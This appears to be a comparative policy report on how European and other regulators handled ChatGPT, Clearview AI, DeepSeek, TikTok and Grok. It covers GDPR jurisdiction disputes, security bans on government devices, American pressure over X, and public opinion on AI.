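On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board created a task force to help the authorities exchange information about ChatGPT. The task force could not fine anyone. Its report, published in May 2024, contained only preliminary views. It found that OpenAI's changes were not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

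The Garante went ahead with its own case, notifying OpenAI of the alleged breaches on 26 January 2024, twenty days before Ireland became the lead authority. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, and it announced the decision on 20 December. The fine came 19 months after an order that had taken ten days to issue.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The court suspended the fine in March 2025 in exchange for a financial guarantee, then annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge ruled only on which authority had jurisdiction on the day of the decision, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

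The GDPR doesn't say what happens when a company opens an EU office in the middle of a case. A 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board says that an unfinished case passes to the authority of the country where the company has set up. Italy's Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, because the opinion says that it "mainly" concerns those. The Garante had sent Ireland its material on continuing breaches and kept the cases about breaches it considered complete, such as OpenAI's failure to report the leak to it.

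The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A regulator's jurisdiction should be clear from the start, which it would not be if it depended on a disputed classification of each breach. The date of the final decision is a simpler test, and by then the Irish regulator had been the lead authority for more than eight months. The judge also noted that other authorities had handed their files on OpenAI to the Irish regulator.

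In *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the ruling is unpersuasive because the judge never explained how Ireland could gain jurisdiction over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish office. If Ireland can't, no authority can punish what happened at the launch, and other companies could escape pending cases by opening an office at the right moment. A single judge made the ruling at first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal.

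By March 2026, no European authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The others had a legal reason to stop once Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024, so this is not quite a fair comparison of how determined each regulator was. Nobody can know how many of their cases would otherwise have ended in a fine.

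### Five complaints against Clearview on one day

Clearview AI, an American company, collects pictures of faces from websites and social media and sells a facial-recognition search tool, mainly to police. It says it holds more than 60 billion images. In 2021 it claimed not to operate in the EU. It had no office there, so no lead authority could take over its cases.

On 27 May 2021 privacy groups filed complaints against the company in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and Britain (Fortune, 2021). Britain had left the EU but kept the GDPR's rules in its own law, so the five authorities received complaints about the same conduct on the same day under nearly identical rules. This is closer to a natural experiment than anything in the ChatGPT case.

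| Country | Result | Time from the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine, early 2022 | About 9 months |
| Britain | £7.5 million fine and an order, May 2022 | 12 months |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | About 14 months |
| France | €20 million fine, October 2022 | 17 months |
| Austria | Finding that Clearview broke the law, without a fine, May 2023 | 24 months |

Italy was again the fastest, and the slowest authority took more than twice as long. Part of the gap may exist because the Italian and British authorities, the first two to finish, were already investigating Clearview before the complaints, as Fortune noted. But a head start does not explain the whole gap, because the French authority had been receiving complaints from individuals since 2020 and still finished fourth.

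France acted against Clearview before Italy did, if speed is measured by the first binding step rather than the first fine. In late 2021, a few months before Italy's fine, France formally ordered the company to stop collecting the data and delete it, then fined it after it failed to comply. Much of the apparent difference in speed therefore comes from the sequence of enforcement steps. Italy's regulator, the Garante, issued an order first and a fine later in the ChatGPT case, but imposed both together on Clearview.

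Regulators in two countries outside the group of five responded very differently. Hamburg's authority acted first, in January 2021, but its response to a single resident protected only that person. It told Clearview to delete the mathematical code derived from the resident's face. The Dutch authority did not act until September 2024, when it imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million.

The penalties were more alike than their timing. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, the GDPR's maximum for a company too small for the limit of 4 per cent of turnover to apply. France added a penalty in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order. With the Dutch fine, the penalties total nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

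Clearview does not seem to have changed much in response to regulators' actions. Daily Research News quotes the Austrian privacy group noyb as saying that the company "simply ignores these actions". In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping to hold Clearview's managers personally liable. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month because it wanted its Italian users back. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had the same powers over both companies, but they worked quickly only on OpenAI because it had something to lose in Italy.

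Clearview appealed the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the GDPR did not cover the company's activities, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. A higher tribunal reversed this two years later and sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the rules. In December 2025 the higher tribunal let Clearview appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, no court had ruled on the company's conduct. A dispute over jurisdiction had delayed the British case, and another later defeated the Italian case against OpenAI, although the legal arguments were different.

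### Complaints, urgent powers and staff

A complaint can oblige a regulator to look at a company, but it doesn't seem to determine how quickly the regulator acts. In 2023 Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted on ChatGPT before France did, on the basis of press reports. The French authority had two complaints by 5 April, according to AFP's *AI bot ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). One came from a campaign group and the other from a developer, David Libeau, who said the chatbot had invented websites and events and attributed them to him. A member of parliament lodged another later. Spain opened its preliminary investigation on its own initiative, ten days after saying that it had received no complaint. In the Clearview case, complaints arrived everywhere at once, but the results were up to 15 months apart.

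National rules on urgent decisions may explain some of the difference, because the GDPR leaves much of the procedure to member states. The president of Italy's regulator, the Garante, could sign the ChatGPT order without first convening the other three members of its board. The Irish authority, by contrast, applied to the High Court in 2024 when it wanted to stop X quickly from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. But these rules don't explain Germany's caution. Each German authority is headed by a single commissioner who doesn't need a board's agreement, and Hesse's could probably have issued an order as quickly as Italy's regulator did.

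Staff and money do not predict which regulator moves first. The German federal and state authorities together employ more people than the privacy regulators of any other member state, and the French authority was larger than the Italian one in 2023. Yet Germany and France sent questions while Italy issued an order. An urgent order takes only a few lawyers and a signature, so resources probably matter more for the long investigation that follows, when officials have to gather evidence, answer the company's arguments and prepare for a court challenge. Even there, the Clearview results give little support to the idea that bigger authorities are faster, because France took 17 months and Greece, with a much smaller authority, took about 14.

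Total fines are an even worse guide to speed. A large total shows that a country hosts big companies and that its regulator has reached some decisions about them, but not how long those decisions took. Ireland's total is among the highest in Europe because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there, yet critics have long accused its authority of being slow. PPC Land cites noyb's estimate that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines against major companies, with billions still under appeal. Across Europe, regulators had announced about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, but courts had annulled or companies were contesting roughly €2.8 billion of that.

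Regulators usually choose not to punish companies under the GDPR. Only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to PPC Land. Italy's treatment of OpenAI was the exception, so an explanation has to account for Italy's unusual speed more than for the slowness of other regulators.

### Caution and habit

Some regulators thought a quick ban would be wrong or would fail. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, warned in April 2023 against rushing into prohibitions that "really aren't going to stand up" (Reuters, *Irish data regulator warns against rushing into chatbot bans*, 2023). The same day, she defended her office's pace, saying critics understood little about finding facts and following fair procedures (Bloomberg, *Silicon Valley's Top EU Data Enforcer Rejects Snipes Over Speed*, 2023).

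The later court ruling does not vindicate Dixon. The judge in Rome annulled the fine only because the case should have moved to Ireland, and described the proceedings of January 2024 as lawfully begun. The temporary order of March 2023 never came before a judge, because OpenAI chose to negotiate. No court has ruled on whether a regulator may stop a chatbot used by millions while it investigates.

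Even so, the doubts about proportionality are reasonable. The €15 million fine was close to the €20 million that Clearview had to pay for mass collection of people's faces, as the Cross-Border Data Forum article points out. According to the same article, OpenAI's failings at launch are hard to dispute, and the Italian order and the European investigations contributed to changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. Those changes came from the order, long before the fine.

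Italy's past practice is the best predictor of what it did in 2023. In early 2021, according to Il Foglio (2023), the Garante similarly stopped the video platform TikTok from using data, then lifted the measure after the company promised stricter age checks. The Garante acted even though TikTok had recently made Ireland its main EU base and so had a lead authority there.

The Garante next acted against Replika, a chatbot that serves as a virtual friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it urgently barred Replika's maker, a small San Francisco company called Luka, from processing Italian users' data, chiefly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. The Garante's objections to Replika, including the missing age check, overlapped with its later objections to ChatGPT. Its officials had therefore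 worked out much of the legal argument, and used the emergency procedure on an AI chatbot, before the leak at OpenAI. They used the procedure again in January 2025, against DeepSeek.

The Replika case also casts doubt on the idea that Italy reacted to ChatGPT because it was famous. The Garante acted just as urgently against Replika's developer, Luka, a much smaller company that no leak had put in the headlines.

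The Garante's habit of issuing urgent orders may come from its board members' personal views or from the institution's routines. The same four people sat on the board from the TikTok order to the OpenAI fine, so the two explanations can't be separated. A better test would be whether a new board kept issuing urgent orders.

The Garante has also been more restrained where another authority was in charge. According to Garante Privacy (2026), it addressed its warning about deepfakes to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that digitally undresses people in photographs. It did not order a stop to Grok, which is hosted on X, a platform the Irish authority oversees. In October 2025, however, it had issued an urgent order against Clothoff, which is run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. This suggests that the one-stop shop does hold Italy back, though the TikTok order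 shows that it doesn't always.

Ireland has not always been slow. In June 2024 its authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. Two months later it applied to the High Court against X, which agreed to stop using the posts permanently, and the case ended in September. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI product before. Dixon had left office earlier that year, so the new leadership may have been bolder. But the Irish authority was also plainly responsible for X and Meta in 2024, whereas in April 2023 it was one of many that could have acted on ChatGPT and had no special duty to go first.

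## Does it matter which country the company comes from?

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, used its urgent powers against an American chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2023 and a Chinese one, DeepSeek, in 2025. DeepSeek released a new model on 20 January 2025, and within days people in most countries were trying its app. AAP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI from government use* reports that the chatbot gave answers similar to its competitors' but cost a fraction as much to train. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost US$600 billion in market value.

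A company's home country can make other governments stricter or more lenient towards its products. They may distrust a product because they think the home country could use it to spy on them, or they may avoid acting against it because the home country would retaliate. The responses to DeepSeek test whether distrust matters, and the responses to X, an American company, test whether fear of retaliation does.

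### Responses to DeepSeek

| Government | Step | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025: privacy authority bans DeepSeek from using the data of people in Italy | The public |
| India | 30 January 2025: minister announces a plan to host the model on Indian servers | Nobody restricted |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025: digital ministry bans it from government departments | Officials |
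| Australia | 4 February 2025: Home Affairs bans it from federal government devices | Officials |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025: DeepSeek stops new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice | The public |
| United States, federal | 19 October 2026: Homeland Security publishes an order to remove it from civilian agencies | Officials |

Italy's Garante banned DeepSeek two days after asking it for information on 28 January. The company had replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed, because the website still worked and registered users in Italy could still log in. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek had failed to answer the main questions, had no representative in the EU, published its privacy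 policy only in English, and stored data in China in breach of the GDPR's safeguards. The ban took effect immediately and had no end date.

Of these objections, only the one about storing data in China had much to do with where the company came from. The Garante had also accused OpenAI of telling users too little and of having no proper legal basis for using their data. OpenAI offered changes, and ChatGPT was back in Italy in about four weeks. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, which left the Garante little to negotiate about.

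Other European privacy regulators reacted much as they had to ChatGPT. The Irish and French authorities sent DeepSeek questions. Berlin's commissioner went further in June 2025 and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the companies to decide whether to remove it.

South Korea's privacy regulator sent DeepSeek its first questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The regulator thought the fixes would take a long time and recommended a pause, which DeepSeek accepted from 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The pause stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website, so the regulator could only urge users not to enter personal information.

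The inspection found that DeepSeek had, without users' consent, sent what Koreans typed to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service and had stopped on 10 April. It had also sent data to companies in the United States, The Express Tribune reported. DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, but it had no age check at registration, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the transferred text and gave it ten days to accept the recommendations, which would count as a formal correction order if accepted. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days, although DeepSeek had accepted only part of what the regulator asked for (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

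Most governments, including those of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, took no public step against DeepSeek. Those three blocked Grok a year later. Grok had many visible victims in their countries and DeepSeek had none, so the kind of harm probably mattered more to them than the company's nationality.

### Protecting the public and protecting the government

Italy and South Korea took a privacy route, in which a regulator looks for breaches of a law that protects everyone. The company can reply or appeal, and the restriction can end when the company changes its service. Taiwan and Australia took a security route, in which the government, as an employer, tells its own staff which software they may use. It doesn't need to prove that the company did anything wrong, and the company has no accusation to answer.

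Press reports often confuse bans on government use with orders that protect the general public. Information Age's *China slams Australia over DeepSeek ban* lists Italy and South Korea among the countries that stopped public servants from using DeepSeek. Several Korean ministries did block it on their own computers in early February, but the Italian order protected the general public. A dataset that recorded all of these as "bans" would hide the difference.

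Most governments that relied on the security route, such as Taiwan, Australia and the United States, regard China as a military threat or a rival. The privacy route depended more on institutions. Countries could use it if they had an independent regulator with powers over foreign companies. The US federal government couldn't, because it has no general privacy law to enforce. South Korea, an American ally with a strong privacy regulator, used both routes.

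Device bans are quick because they require little legal process. In Australia, the head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue a security direction after taking technical advice, and every federal body has to obey it. Western Australia's ban gave state bodies until 19 February 2025 to report that they had complied (WA Government, 2025). Some states acted before the federal government, and others, including Queensland and South Australia, followed within days.

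The bans are also narrower than officials' reasons for them would suggest. If DeepSeek passes what people type to Beijing, a ban on official phones doesn't protect anyone else. The US Department of Homeland Security warned in 2026 that federal agencies' use of DeepSeek could yield intelligence on "US persons and/or government agencies", but its order didn't cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). To protect private users in the same way, a government would have to justify restricting its own citizens, which in the United States means passing a law and defending it in court.

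### The slow American order and India's alternative

The US federal government was slow to ban DeepSeek despite distrust of China. The Navy, the Department of Commerce and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia separately banned it from official devices, but the order covering all civilian agencies became public only on 19 October 2026, about 21 months after the chatbot's surge. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Australia introduced a federal ban eight days after Nvidia's shares fell.

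The American order is broader than the Australian one. It covers services that other companies have built with DeepSeek's model, as well as DeepSeek's own products, and forbids agencies to buy either. An agency therefore has to find out which of its suppliers use DeepSeek in their software. Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) quotes the department's worry that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

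India's government took nearly the opposite view. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would run the models on its own servers. Users' questions would then stay in the country, and DeepSeek would not see them.

Local hosting removes part of the risk. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million lines of chat histories and access keys open to the internet, and a copy of its model on Indian servers would not have sent it any chats to leak. But some weaknesses are in the model itself. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes tests that the US government's AI standards centre published in October 2025. The centre ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and still found them vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks,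 which get a model to ignore its safety rules. That supports the American decision to include third-party services, though vulnerability to jailbreaks is a different problem from spying.

India's choice is surprising given its 2020 ban on Chinese apps such as TikTok, which came weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their border. By January 2025 the two governments had agreed on border patrols and were repairing relations. Both cases involved Chinese companies, so the home country can't explain the change by itself. Better relations may help explain it, and so may the technology, because India could not have hosted TikTok without ByteDance.

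### TikTok as the precedent

Many governments had banned TikTok from official devices two years before DeepSeek appeared. Taiwan did so in December 2022, and the US Congress passed a law that month to remove it from federal devices. The European Commission, Canada and Britain followed in February and March 2023, and Australia on 4 April. No single scandal prompted these bans, and TikTok had been popular for years by then. Similar bans on DeepSeek took days or weeks, probably because officials could reuse the reasoning and procedure from the TikTok bans.

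Officials who restricted TikTok and DeepSeek gave different reasons, and each reason suggests a different remedy:

- The Chinese government might obtain users' data, which a change of owner or local hosting would make harder.
- The software might give a foreign state a way into official networks, which only removal prevents.
- The owner might quietly shape what users see. American lawmakers raised this about TikTok, and it is a reason to force a sale.
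- The company might break ordinary privacy law, which it can correct.
- The product might harm users through its content, whoever owns it.

The American law against TikTok explicitly depended on which country controlled the app. Passed in April 2024, it covered apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek's release, relying on the danger to users' data rather than the possible manipulation of what they saw. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the US business in January 2026. No comparable law followed for DeepSeek, although the argument about data applies equally to it.

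Other governments blocked TikTok for everyone because of its content. Indonesia did so for about a week in July 2018, over pornography and other material it considered unsuitable for children, and lifted the block when the company promised more moderators. Albania blocked it in 2025 after a teenager killed a schoolmate in a quarrel that had continued online. Indonesia treated the Chinese app in 2018 much as it treated the American Grok in 2026. It blocked each one quickly, negotiated, and allowed it to return on conditions.

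In the EU, the location of a company's European office can matter more than where its owners live. Ireland's privacy authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly for transferring Europeans' data to China, after an inquiry that lasted more than three and a half years. Italy took no more than two days to object to DeepSeek storing data in China. TikTok has its main EU office in Ireland, so the EU's one-stop-shop rule gave the Irish authority the lead. DeepSeek had no EU office, so any national authority could act.

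### The same authority and companies from two countries

Comparing how one authority treated products from different home states removes many of the differences between countries.

| Authority | American product | Chinese product |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | ChatGPT, 2023: urgent ban, lifted after about four weeks | DeepSeek, 2025: urgent ban with no end date |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, 2023–24: five-month inspection without a halt | DeepSeek, 2025: downloads halted for 72 days |
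| Indonesia's communications ministry | Grok, 2026: nationwide block, later lifted | TikTok, 2018: nationwide block, lifted after about a week |
| Australia's federal government | No general ban on American chatbots | TikTok and DeepSeek: banned from official devices |
| US federal government | Agencies adopt Grok during the scandal | TikTok and DeepSeek: banned from official devices |

The first three authorities dealt with the public's exposure and were willing to act against companies from either country. The South Korean regulator was harsher on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had admitted to ignoring local law, and the regulator could draw on its experience from the earlier inspection. In the last two rows, the difference in treatment matches the company's home country much more closely.

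Five authorities are too few to prove a rule, and the products differ in more than their country of origin. But the pattern is consistent with governments' choices about Huawei's telecoms equipment, which a statistical study has examined across many more countries.

### American pressure over X

China objected publicly to the Australian and American bans on DeepSeek, but it could do little about them. Graeme Smith, a China expert at the Australian National University, told Shepparton News (*Call for data diplomacy with China after DeepSeek ban*) that Beijing was unlikely to retaliate because Australia had no equivalent of DeepSeek for it to block. A ban on official devices also does the company little harm, so its home state has less reason to contest it.

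The United States has far more leverage over Europe and Britain, which depend on it for trade and defence. It began using this leverage well before the Grok scandal. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) describes a campaign by leading Republicans and technology companies using trade talks, diplomacy and congressional investigations. Its main target was the Digital Services Act, which American officials call censorship. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who "censor" Americans, and in August Trump threatened countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Vice-President JD Vance had already linked American support for NATO to how the EU regulated X, according to the Centre for European Reform, a think tank.

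The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first penalty under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that the Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which could help scammers impersonate others. It also found that X kept a poor archive of advertisements and gave researchers too little access to public data. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Act, and Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Center would count Grok's images a few weeks later.

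X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine in February 2026. On 24 September the US government applied to join the case on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) gives two main reasons:

- The Commission was applying its law to American companies that, in the department's view, are not present in its territory.
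- The Commission had treated Musk personally, and the companies he controls, as one "provider", which ignored the legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

The argument over whether the Commission may count all of Musk's companies as part of the provider could affect later cases more than this one. The Act caps fines at 6 per cent of the provider's turnover, so a fine of €120 million is lawful if that turnover is at least €2 billion. The argument matters for a much larger penalty, such as one over Grok.

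The court decides who may intervene, and earlier American attempts are not encouraging. The first Trump administration tried and failed to join Apple's challenge to a €13 billion Irish tax bill, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼*.

The Apple case suggests that the US government defends large American companies in general, but Elon Musk's companies have had special attention. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) notes that the Justice Department had intervened for a Musk company two months earlier, in a lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi. Home states can also protect a company by doing nothing, as critics said the US aviation regulator did when it delayed grounding the Boeing 737 MAX.

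### Did the pressure slow enforcement?

The first X case opened on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and took nearly two years. About 13 months of that passed before Trump took office in January 2025, so pressure from his administration can't explain the whole delay.

The Irish Times' *How Trump protects big tech from big Brussels* (2025) gives another explanation. X had sent an extensive rebuttal, and officials spent more than a year strengthening their case because they were sure X would appeal any fine. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government that expects a fight with Washington has more reason to prepare carefully.

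The Commission kept acting against American companies. It opened the Grok case seven weeks after the fine, while the dispute over the visa bans was still fresh. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that EU officials privately thought the attacks were more likely to hinder than help the EU's own plans to cut regulation, because no European leader wants to be seen giving in. Cook and Chan reported that after the US intervention in September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court and did not expect the case to hurt wider relations with Washington, including the tariff talks.

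Signs of softness are easier to find in how the Commission treated X after opening a case. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, although a board of national regulators had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points and gave X six months to carry out the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

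The Commission was also harsher, at least at the start, on a Chinese-owned app. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok that paid users to watch videos, and announced the same day that it intended to suspend the reward scheme with interim measures. TikTok withdrew the scheme within two days. When the Commission opened the Grok case, an official ruled out interim measures, but X had restricted the feature by then, which is a good reason for the difference. The TikTok case also came before the American campaign, so it doesn't show what the Commission would do to a Chinese company today.

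The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the illegality of Grok's content is unusually clear, so a weak result would leave little hope for harder cases. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. That omission should make a breach easier to show, although the Commission still has to establish that Grok is part of X's service or a related system. The first case took two years, so ten months is not unusual, and the delay alone is not evidence that pressure from Washington worked.

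The evidence from Britain is thinner. A Republican member of Congress threatened sanctions if Britain banned X, and the State Department warned Britain after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom did not drop the case, but by October it had not reached even a provisional decision. Its slow procedure explains the delay at least as well as American pressure does, and its independence from the ministers who negotiate with Washington gives it some protection from that pressure. American pressure may have mattered more to the choice not to seek a block, but outsiders cannot tell because X changed Grok before Ofcom had to decide.

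The pressure extends beyond Europe. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* notes that American companies see a chance to push back against similar rules in South Korea, whose privacy regulator acted quickly on DeepSeek.

### Were the bans "country-agnostic"?

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the DeepSeek ban "country-agnostic" and said it was about the risk to the government. Some evidence supports this. In February 2025 Australia also banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from federal devices, and a July 2024 direction told federal bodies to check all their technology for foreign ownership, control or influence, not only from China. Both rules are in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

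Every product that Australia ordered off official devices by name between 2023 and 2026 had a Chinese or Russian owner. In February 2026, a direction on weaknesses in network equipment from the American company Cisco required federal bodies to install updates and check for intrusions, but not to remove the equipment. Western Australia's government wrote that its position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products, and the federal government imposed no general ban on similar American services.

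Other governments have written rules that really were neutral about a company's home country. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In 2023, France banned "recreational" apps from officials' work phones, including American ones such as Netflix as well as TikTok. Both governments worried about confidential data leaving the office, whichever company received it.

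It can be reasonable to treat a company's home state as part of the risk. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, so a Chinese company can't credibly promise foreign users that it would refuse. The EU's highest court made a similar judgment about the United States when it struck down data-transfer agreements in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. European governments still kept American software in their offices.

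Officials used the company's home state to decide how risky the product was, so Burke's phrase is misleading if it suggests that the home state did not matter. It is accurate if it means that Australia would ban a product from any country it considers hostile.

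## How do public anger, domestic politics and economic stakes shape the response?

Governments face pressure at home as well as from abroad. Voters may be angry about an incident, opposition politicians may use it against ministers, and jobs may depend on the company involved. But public worry about AI doesn't seem to explain which governments reacted fastest to the Grok images. Surveys from the year before suggest that the fastest reactions tended to come from countries where people were less worried.

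### Worried publics and slow governments

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. That spring, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results. The table shows both measures alongside the number of days from 2 January 2026 to each government's first formal action over Grok.

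| Country | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Trust their government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | First formal action over Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 65% | Day 0 |
| Japan | 28% | 32% | None known |
| Indonesia | 32% | 76% | Day 8 (block) |
| France | 35% | 42% | Day 0 |
| Britain | 39% | 39% | Day 10 |
| Canada | 45% | 40% | Day 13 |
| Brazil | 48% | 48% | None known (warning on day 18) |
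| Australia | 49% | 46% | None known |
| United States | 50% | 31% | None by a federal body by day 14 |
| Malaysia | Not surveyed | 73% | Day 9 (block) |

Neither survey covered the Philippines.

About half of adults in Brazil, Australia and the United States were mainly concerned about AI. Brazilian authorities gave xAI 30 days to fix the chatbot, but that warning does not count as a formal action, and no national formal action is on record for Australia or the United States. A rank correlation compares the order of countries on two scales and runs from −1 to 1. For the nine countries that Pew surveyed, the correlation between worry and slowness to act is 0.64 if the four without a formal action tie for last place. It is 0.93 without Japan, and 0.49 if California's investigation counts as the American action. The more worried countries tend to be slower in all three versions, but with so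 few countries the link could be a coincidence.

Public worry about AI probably doesn't slow governments down. Four of the five most worried countries in the table are rich English-speaking democracies, where regulators tend to have more steps to complete before they can restrict a company. Pew's question was also broad, covering AI at work, at school and at the doctor's, and a person can look forward to those uses and still want Grok blocked.

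A sudden rise in public worry about AI might matter more than the level of worry, but the evidence from India and France is mixed. Between 2024 and 2025, Ipsos recorded its sharpest rise in nervousness in India, at 14 percentage points, and India was among the first to act. France acted the same day, although the share of French people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks had grown by 10 points since 2022.

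Indonesia and Malaysia, the two blocking countries with survey data, were among the most optimistic about AI. More than 80 per cent of people in each expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI, and more of them felt excited than nervous about AI products. In the 2026 edition of the survey, 76 per cent of Indonesians and 71 per cent of Malaysians were excited (Ipsos, 2026). Pew found less enthusiasm in Indonesia, where 32 per cent were mainly concerned, 14 per cent mainly excited and 49 per cent equally both. The results differ at least partly because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that many people feel both.

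Trust in government separates the countries that blocked Grok from those that did not better than worry does. Trust was about twice as high in Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked it, as in Britain. A minister takes less political risk in blocking a popular product if they expect the public to accept the decision. But Singapore, where trust was 81 per cent, and Thailand, where it was 70 per cent, did not block Grok. Neither did India, where 89 per cent told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

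The trust figures are also less reliable than they look. Fewer than half of Australians trusted their government in the Ipsos survey, but Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* lists Australia among the countries where about two-thirds or more did. In most countries, Pew found more trust among supporters of the governing party, so the figure partly reflects how popular the government was that spring.

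### Anger at the images themselves

Opinion about the images was far more one-sided than opinion about AI. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* reports that 96 per cent of the British public opposed letting companies generate "undressed" images of children, and 87 per cent opposed it for images of adults. Most people already disliked Musk, so the scandal did not turn the public against him. In the same survey, 73 per cent had an unfavourable view of him, about as many as the previous September.

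Ipsos' *Britons support banning phones in schools* reports a poll of 1,088 adults from 16 to 19 January, just after X had restricted Grok. Of those polled, 73 per cent favoured fining social media companies that let users share such images, and 67 per cent favoured banning the companies. Support for a ban was 72 per cent among women and 62 per cent among men. Indonesia had blocked only Grok, and Britain blocked neither Grok nor X, so two-thirds of respondents supported a harsher step than either government had taken. The question didn't name X, and respondents might have answered differently if reminded that a ban would close their own accounts.

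*Nearly half of Europeans would back banning Musk's X* (Farrant, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted the EU to act further if X kept breaking its rules, and about two-thirds of those, or 47 per cent of all respondents, wanted a ban. The survey did not measure anger about Grok, because the questionnaire (YouGov, 2026) asked about the fine of December 2025, which came before the scandal. But the interviews took place between 14 and 22 January, when the images were in the news, so many people probably had them in mind.

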